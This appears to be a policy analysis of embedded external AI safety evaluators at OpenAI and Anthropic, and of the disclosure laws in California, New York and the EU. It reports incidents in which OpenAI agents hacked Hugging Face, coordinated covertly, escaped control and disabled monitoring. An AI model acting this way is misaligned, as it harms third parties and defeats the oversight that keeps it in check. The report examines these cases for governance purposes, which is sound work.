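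METR's leverage is its ability to publish. If Anthropic ended the programme after a harsh report, METR could presumably say so, and Anthropic would look foolish after publicly urging its rivals to accept embedded evaluators. That gives Anthropic a reason to tolerate criticism as long as it cares about looking consistent. The prospect of publicity would have less effect on a company that had never taken such a position, or on Anthropic under different leaders.

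## OpenAI's four outside assessors and the limits on their access

OpenAI also brought outside evaluators into the company in 2026, but on narrower terms than METR got at Anthropic or than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The promise followed a serious failure in July. OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the investigation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

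On 12 September, Sam Altman followed Anthropic's lead and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, the company published its principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wanted them to examine specific safety claims, stated precisely enough for evidence to count against them. For example, they might examine whether a training method rewards deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before the findings were published, and could request redactions. Apollo Research, which would soon sign with OpenAI, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody acted on their findings.

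NPR then reported on 9 October that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. The three said afterwards that they feared the company was backing away from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has responded to doubts about its commitment by saying that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) doesn't give the company's reasons for the dismissals, and the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that the three were fired for supporting outside scrutiny.

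On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

### Four pilots with different jobs

Apollo has the broadest assignment. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that hard tests don't bring it out, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. One claim can be false even if another is true. For example, a model might never have tried to switch off a monitor during internal use but still do so in a test designed to tempt it.

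METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR decides what to look for within boundaries OpenAI set, and it can test versions of the model saved at different points in the run. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for an assessment of the company's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model deceives people, manipulates them or cheats to earn a reward. It will judge both the models and the quality of the tests. In the virology case, this would mean asking whether the questions could have revealed a dangerous model. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

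Goodfire has a different role, which is to study the inner workings of models. OpenAI says the findings will be mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but helping a company debug its training isn't an audit, however useful it is, and it would be misleading to count Goodfire as a fourth independent check on OpenAI's claims.

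### What they may see, hear and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also get a large number of transcripts from past training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

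Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could also use them to exclude an evaluator it found inconvenient. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and time for OpenAI to respond before an assessor publishes.

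The rules on Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff are stricter than an internal auditor would accept. OpenAI keeps a list of employees approved to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer worried about a training run might reasonably decide that approaching Apollo isn't worth the trouble or the risk. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, which helps when Apollo already knows whom to ask for.

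Apollo also can't publish an employee's claim unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer in the virology case tells an evaluator that someone moved the danger threshold a week before the release. If the evaluator finds the old threshold in dated minutes, the finding can go in the report, subject to redaction. If there are no minutes, OpenAI has to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

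The case for attestation is reasonable, because employees misremember things and a junior engineer may not know that another team ran the missing test. But the rule is weakest when an employee knows something embarrassing that nobody wrote down, which is when the evaluator needs it most.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe the effect of the redactions, and Transluce has a similar right. As with METR's study of Anthropic, readers will probably see the conclusion but little of the evidence for it.

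Transluce also agreed not to publish any results about internal-only models. If it caught an unreleased model deceiving its testers, the public wouldn't hear about it from Transluce while the model stayed inside the company. This is a large gap because the programme grew out of concern about what models do before release.

Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the committee. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee. This is close to the reporting line in the White House accord, and OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's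 earlier, much stronger pledge.

These terms still have limits, but they are better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved what outside assessors published. Its sample contracts classed the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An assessor bound by such a contract could have needed permission to tell readers about the restrictions on what it published. Apollo now has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain the conditions and limits of its work in public.

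### A standard for reporting the conditions

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Those working conditions affect how much readers can rely on its findings.

Two reports could both conclude, "We found no sign of deception," after very different evaluations. One evaluator might have had six weeks, access to the model's raw reasoning and a free choice of tests, while the other had two days, a list of questions approved by the developer and hopes of winning another contract. The second report would be much weaker evidence, but a reader who saw only the conclusions couldn't know that.

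A common standard would be most useful if everybody adopted it, because readers could then compare an assessment at OpenAI with one at Anthropic without piecing the terms together from blog posts. If a developer offers poor access, the assessment will still be poor even if the evaluator records this faithfully, but the record will make it harder to advertise the assessment as thorough.

### The two companies' terms

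The table sets the terms that Apollo and Transluce have made public beside METR's at Anthropic. METR's terms at OpenAI may differ.

| | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models, records and evaluations | Internal tools and systems, about as freely as Anthropic's own risk team |
| Length | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | Meant to continue |
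| What the company may remove | Confidential information, at OpenAI's request | Confidential information, but no veto over publication |
| What evaluators may say about redactions | How they affect the conclusions | That they exist, and whether findings depend significantly on the missing material |
| Unreleased models | Transluce can't publish results | METR drew on such results in its November study, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |

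Anthropic gives METR much broader access, which matters because evaluators often don't know in advance where the problems are. One advantage of OpenAI's programme is that it involves several organisations with different skills, so readers needn't depend on one group's judgement. Another is that a board member is guaranteed to read Transluce's unredacted report. Anthropic also works with several evaluators, but the others get less access than METR.

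### A promise not kept

The critics' simplest complaint is that OpenAI did not deliver what it promised, which seems hard to dispute. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. In a post quoted by NPR, Korbak called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

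Access to Slack matters because messages show what people were worried about before a decision, while formal documents tend to record the decision itself. In the virology case, the safety case would give the final threshold, but a message asking why it had changed on Tuesday would be in Slack.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, but says it will share what it learns to help establish them. NPR reported that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access" to highly sensitive models and research tools. Both points have some merit. AEF-1 and Apollo's principles are a start, but they are recent and largely untested in programmes like this one. Limited access can also be enough to answer a narrow question. METR may learn a great deal about one training run without reading anyone's messages, though its report would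 not be a verdict on the whole company.

But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why the pilots gave less access than Altman pledged. There was no standard when he pledged "employee-like" access either, and Anthropic gave METR something close to it a month later.

### Does each outsider make a leak more likely?

Security is the better argument for limiting access, because every outsider who can read a secret is one more person a spy could bribe, trick or hack. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) appeared beside a summary of a Financial Times report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems were already highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. Attackers have also targeted METR, but they did not reach anything sensitive.

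How much this matters depends on how many people know the secret already. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that 1,000 employees can read a set of files and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The expected number of leaks is

1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 a year.

A pessimistic assumption is that each of six outsiders is ten times as likely to leak as an employee. Adding them raises the expected number of leaks by 6 × 0.001 = 0.006, from 0.1 to 0.106, an increase of 6 percent. For a secret that only ten employees know, the same six outsiders would raise the expected number from 0.001 to 0.007, which is seven times as high.

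Security is a strong reason to withhold the few things that a company hides from most of its own staff, such as the details of a new training method, but a much weaker reason to withhold policies, incident reports and message channels that hundreds of employees can open. Searching all those channels at once would reveal more than reading any one of them, so an evaluator's searches should leave a record. OpenAI could give outsiders the widely shared material freely and ask them to justify each request for the rest.

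Many of the other precautions are already in place. Transluce's staff will work on site, on OpenAI's devices, after OpenAI has screened them. Redaction protects secrets in what is published, which is separate from limiting what an evaluator may read. A list of approved employees may prevent accidental disclosures, but it does little to stop a spy and gives OpenAI a say in who talks to the assessors.

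Limiting access creates its own security risk, because outsiders can find weaknesses that insiders have missed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that two outsiders with deep access found gaps in OpenAI's internal oversight in the summer of 2026. OpenAI later extended that oversight. The outsiders' three-week visit suggests that OpenAI can manage the risk of deep access when it wants an answer badly enough, but it was too short to prove that a permanent team would be safe.

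### "One part of one model's training"

The pilots have not yet led to published findings, and OpenAI and Apollo have publicly disagreed about the scope of Apollo's assessment. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had understood the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". The two organisations were still in talks on 5 December.

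The November announcement is consistent with both readings. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI offered "selected" models and saved versions, "relevant" training data, and researchers who could explain them, but it didn't say who would make the selection. Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access might follow, while Meinke was describing the whole assignment. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so it signed knowing that the access would be limited.

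If Meinke's description is right, though, Apollo can't do the job OpenAI announced. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether any model had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it, which is one of the four claims Apollo is supposed to assess. In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

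OpenAI has more at stake than one pilot. Faisal notes that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the American government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has offered outside organisations like Apollo as the alternative. When private negotiation fails, those organisations can complain in public or leave. Chen said OpenAI was disappointed by Meinke's "attempt to influence decision making" during the talks, but Apollo has few other ways to influence the company's decisions.

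## What California and New York make developers disclose

OpenAI and Apollo have to negotiate over access because neither California nor New York makes developers admit outside assessors. Both states require disclosure instead. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, large developers must publish their safety promises, report on their new models and tell the state about the worst accidents.

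### What SB 53 requires

The main duty falls on large frontier developers, which exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute doesn't set these danger thresholds itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, explains that developers only have to describe "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks.

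A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The company in the virology case would clearly have to cover pathogens in its framework. But it could change the framework at any time, as long as it published any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. If managers raised the danger threshold a week before the release, the public might not find out until three weeks after the model came out.

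A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report by the time of release. Smaller frontier developers must give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include all this in the system card, the document that leading developers usually publish with a new model.

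Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or injury, so a theft that hurt no one might not have to be reported. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

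Large developers must also give the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must report to the legislature each year on incidents, using anonymised, combined figures, so the public has no official count for the law's first year yet.

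A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act doesn't give any state office a routine right to read that version.

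SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. An older state law protects every California-based employee who reports a suspected breach of SB 53 to the authorities or a supervisor, according to METR's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

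The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, for which $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would still have to report incidents, but it wouldn't face a fine under the act for hiding one.

### New York's version

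New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have required a yearly audit by an independent third party and given state officials the unredacted safety protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it that December after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments were signed on 27 March 2026.

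The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original, drops its audit requirement and copies long passages from California's law. The remaining differences between the two states' laws are mostly in New York's favour, except that New York's act has no whistleblower section.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
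| Safety framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
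| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for staff who work on risk | None in the act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The new office could prove to be the most important difference. It is part of the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers, and it can write rules, including ones that require more reporting. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its main owners and a contact person. The developer must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office therefore has funding and a contact at each large developer, which is a start on supervision, but unlike the EU's AI Office, it has no express power to test models.

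### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to limit laws like these. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). President Trump then issued an executive order to limit state regulation, though an order can't repeal a state's statute. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Those would include the California and New York laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes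 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In early December 2026, California's law was still in force and New York's was due to take effect in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Both states can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still get a copy of every report.

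Courts can also stop a state from enforcing its AI law. In April, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing its law until the court rules on xAI's request to block it (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Colorado's law deals with discrimination, so the case may be of little use in predicting how SB 53 would fare in court.

### What a reader still can't tell

In the virology case, the company could publish the sentence "We tested the model for help with pathogens, and it scored below our threshold," and readers could not tell from it whether the test was hard or easy.

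Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can't punish a false statement until someone discovers it is false. California's emergency office must review the incident reports it receives, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company's test records. The ban also exempts statements a company made in good faith if they were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's August statement about the pace of its research, which METR thought could have been more informative, would probably be exempt.

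An auditor could check the test records, and California nearly required audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give a young industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee. Legislators removed the audits in September 2025 to meet opponents' objections. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so neither has rules on who picks the auditor, what the auditor sees or which standard applies. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

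That leaves employees as the most likely source of a correction. The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower section, and the committee noted that outside testers and auditors lost its protection as a result. The outsiders now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic may be the people best placed to notice a false claim, but SB 53 protects them less than it protects the companies' own safety staff.

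### The first year under SB 53

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model couldn't work autonomously for long enough to need the extra safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, had read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work.

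The accusation is decent evidence that disclosure can work. Within weeks of the law taking effect, a small group with no inside access to OpenAI compared the company's promise with what it had published about a model and found an apparent breach. But the published documents weren't enough to establish how autonomous the model was. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, also thinks SB 53 requires very little. Fortune quoted Johnston as saying that a company can choose its own safety plan and revise it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

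The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. On 16 November, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

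OpenAI may not have had to report most of those incidents under SB 53. The Hugging Face attack apparently caused no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The agents' behaviour might qualify as deception, but lawyers could dispute whether an attack that grew out of a hacking test happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A later discovery seems to fit the law's criteria more closely. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The public can't check whether OpenAI also filed an incident report, because those reports are confidential.

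The older laws may have been more useful because SB 53 lets the state seek only a fine. Under the older laws, California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines under those laws are smaller, at $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

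Evidence on voluntary disclosure is less encouraging. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index had added harder questions and new companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any developer became more secretive. The edition appeared before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law helped.

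Companies published least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. SB 53 requires them to disclose almost none of this, so it would fill little of the gap. A high score on the index wouldn't solve the virology problem either, because the index gives credit for publishing information, and its researchers can't audit the tests behind that information.

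### Why make companies publish?

Disclosure lets outsiders hold a company to what it has published. Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked only criticism, but the framework is now a legal commitment. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason. In a letter that the committee reproduced, it argued that developers of more powerful models could otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Requiring every large developer to publish prevents any of them from gaining an advantage by being the first to stop.

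As with audits against a company's own framework, though, a company that promises little is unlikely to break its promises. Publishing the framework helps somewhat, because customers, journalists and rivals can criticize it if it is vague. A minimum standard would help more, but neither state has written one.

Companies and governments could also learn from one another's reports. The California expert group whose report led to SB 53 cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer while policymakers lacked the evidence to act. A published risk assessment may also help another laboratory spot a danger in its own model. Incident reports could be even more useful, since several companies may be having the same kind of accident without knowing it. But the states keep those reports secret, and engineers can't tell from an anonymised yearly total which safeguard failed.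 A short technical account of each incident, published once the company has fixed the fault, would be more useful.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations warned that the state would need to protect the summaries of internal risk from criminals and foreign adversaries, and that weak protection could "unintentionally make us less safe". This worry is reasonable, because the emergency office that receives the summaries may have little experience of guarding such material. But the summaries needn't describe how to exploit anything, and the act requires the office to restrict access to staff who need the information. Published documents carry even less risk, because the company can remove dangerous details first.

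The same groups objected to explaining redactions and wanted the law to exempt trade secrets and other confidential information altogether. A full exemption would save companies some trouble, but readers would have no way of knowing that a document was incomplete. Companies can explain a redaction without revealing the secret. A rival would learn very little from "We removed two paragraphs on how our pathogen filter works," but a biologist would know what to ask about.

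They also argued that a $1 million fine for a clerical error would be excessive, that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts, and that companies should get at least 60 days to correct a breach before facing a penalty. The act already partly addresses these concerns, because a developer can file a short report and amend it later, and the fine depends on how serious the violation is. A right to correct late or incomplete forms would do little harm. Extending it to safety breaches would be a mistake, because a company could then release a model without the promised safeguards, sell it for two months and add them on the last day.

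The constitutional objection is harder to judge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Elon Musk's company X, finding that part of a California law probably compelled speech unconstitutionally by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions on the chance of a catastrophe, which is disputed. The state could reply that courts have long allowed it to require factual information about products, and that SB 53 lets the company choose its own thresholds and conclusions. That reply looks stronger for test results than for a company's view of which risks are acceptable.

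### Reports tied to a release

The timing of disclosure may matter as much as its content. Tying reports to releases is convenient because companies are already testing their models and writing system cards then, but that is also when they are most rushed. If a launch can't go ahead without a risk report, managers will press safety staff to finish the report, and researchers may drop better work to write a poor one.

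Reports tied to a model's release also come late, because by then the company's own staff may have used the model for months and a thief could have stolen it. OpenAI hadn't released the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, so no release report would have covered them. Tying the rules to releases may encourage a company's staff to think that a model is safe as long as nobody outside can use it. If releasing a model brings more scrutiny than keeping it internal, a company also has one more reason not to release its best models.

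The law could instead require reports on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, or allow a month or so after each release. A quarterly report could cover every model the company had used that quarter, whether or not it was on sale. The law could add a special duty for internal models that are far more capable than anything the company has released and have been in use for longer than a set time. To protect commercial plans, it could let the company wait a few months before publishing the details.

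California and New York already get part of this from the quarterly summaries of internal risk that developers send them. But the summaries are confidential, and developers must summarise "any assessment", so a company that did few assessments could send very little. It would still have to follow whatever its framework promised about assessing internal use. Publishing redacted summaries would give outsiders their first regular view of models that companies haven't released. The original version of SB 53 would have made large developers disclose these assessments publicly.

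A drawback of fixed schedules is that a model could be on sale for almost three months before its report appeared. Requiring the report before a company first used a model internally would not help much, since it would only move the rush to finish it to an earlier date. A sensible compromise would keep a short factual notice at release, with the main test results, and move the longer analysis to the quarterly report.

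Any delay also means judging a newer model by results from an older one. That is tolerable if models improve gradually and companies leave a margin by making their safeguards strong enough for whatever they might train in the next six months. The margin shrinks as research speeds up. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, three months between reports now covers about as much progress as six months used to, and a schedule that seemed frequent when California wrote it may need to become monthly.

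## The European Union's AI Office as a continuing supervisor

The European Union's AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises frontier developers more continuously than any other public authority. A company that sells one of the most advanced models in Europe must report to the Office when the model goes on sale, when it changes and usually every six months after that. The Office can ask questions between reports, and since August 2026 the Commission can fine a company that doesn't answer them.

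In a few lines, the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these duties in detail over 40 pages. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive proof.

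### One model, from notice to update

Suppose the company in the virology case has signed the Code and plans to sell its next model in Europe from 1 July. The table applies real deadlines to invented dates.

| Date | What happens | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Engineers realise that training will pass 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission by 15 March |
| 12 April | Four weeks have passed since the notice | An approved safety framework, which the AI Office gets unredacted within five business days |
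| May | Outside evaluators test the model | Enough access, time and information for the evaluators |
| 1 July | The model goes on sale | A model report to the AI Office |
| 15 September | Engineers want to add a tool that makes the model much better at laboratory work | A new risk assessment and an updated report before customers get the tool |
| 10 October | The company discovers that a thief has copied the model's weights | A first incident report within five days, then one at least every four weeks until the company has dealt with the theft, and a final one within 60 days after that |
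| 15 March | Six months have passed since the last update | Another updated report, if the model is still among the company's most capable and has changed |

The AI Office can learn about a model while it is still in training, because the two-week notice period starts when the company knows the model will cross the threshold. The company can argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the company can present new evidence after six months and ask it to reconsider, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

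The safety framework has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large numbers of people or of powerful ones. For each risk, the company sets measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and estimates when the model will reach the next. The company still decides where the tiers begin, but it promises to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. That margin must allow for testers failing to draw out everything the model can do, so a virology score just below the threshold might not leave enough room.

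If managers raised that threshold a week before the release, they would have to record how and why. The AI Office would have the new version by about the day of the release, whereas under California's rules the public might wait another three weeks for it.

In the model report, the company argues that the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It also describes how it ran and scored each test and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Samwald and colleagues require at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from every relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. A biologist there could read the samples and judge whether the virology questions were hard, which nobody could do from the company's published sentence. The company can't redact the report unless a national security law requires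 it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter version without delay.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The Code counts cyberattacks as breaches, so the five-day deadline seems to apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, whereas California's law may not require a report at all.

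The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial details.

### When outsiders have to test the model

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model before release. The company chooses the evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office. They can't depend on the company financially, and the company can't control their conclusions. They should also get adequate access to the model, which may include its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards.

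The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. This suggests that practice can fall well short of what the Code's drafters had in mind. It doesn't put Anthropic in breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

A company can skip the external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't add to the risk, and the company must not know of any other difference that would make it more dangerous. This exemption makes sense for a small, cheap version of an existing model. A new flagship model would rarely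 qualify for every risk, though it might qualify for one. If it were better at programming but no better at virology, the company could skip the external virology test. The company makes this judgement itself but must justify it in the model report.

The other exception applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few hundred people do this work at specialised organisations, so some good-faith searches will fail. But a company could also make its search fail by offering unattractive terms, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms.

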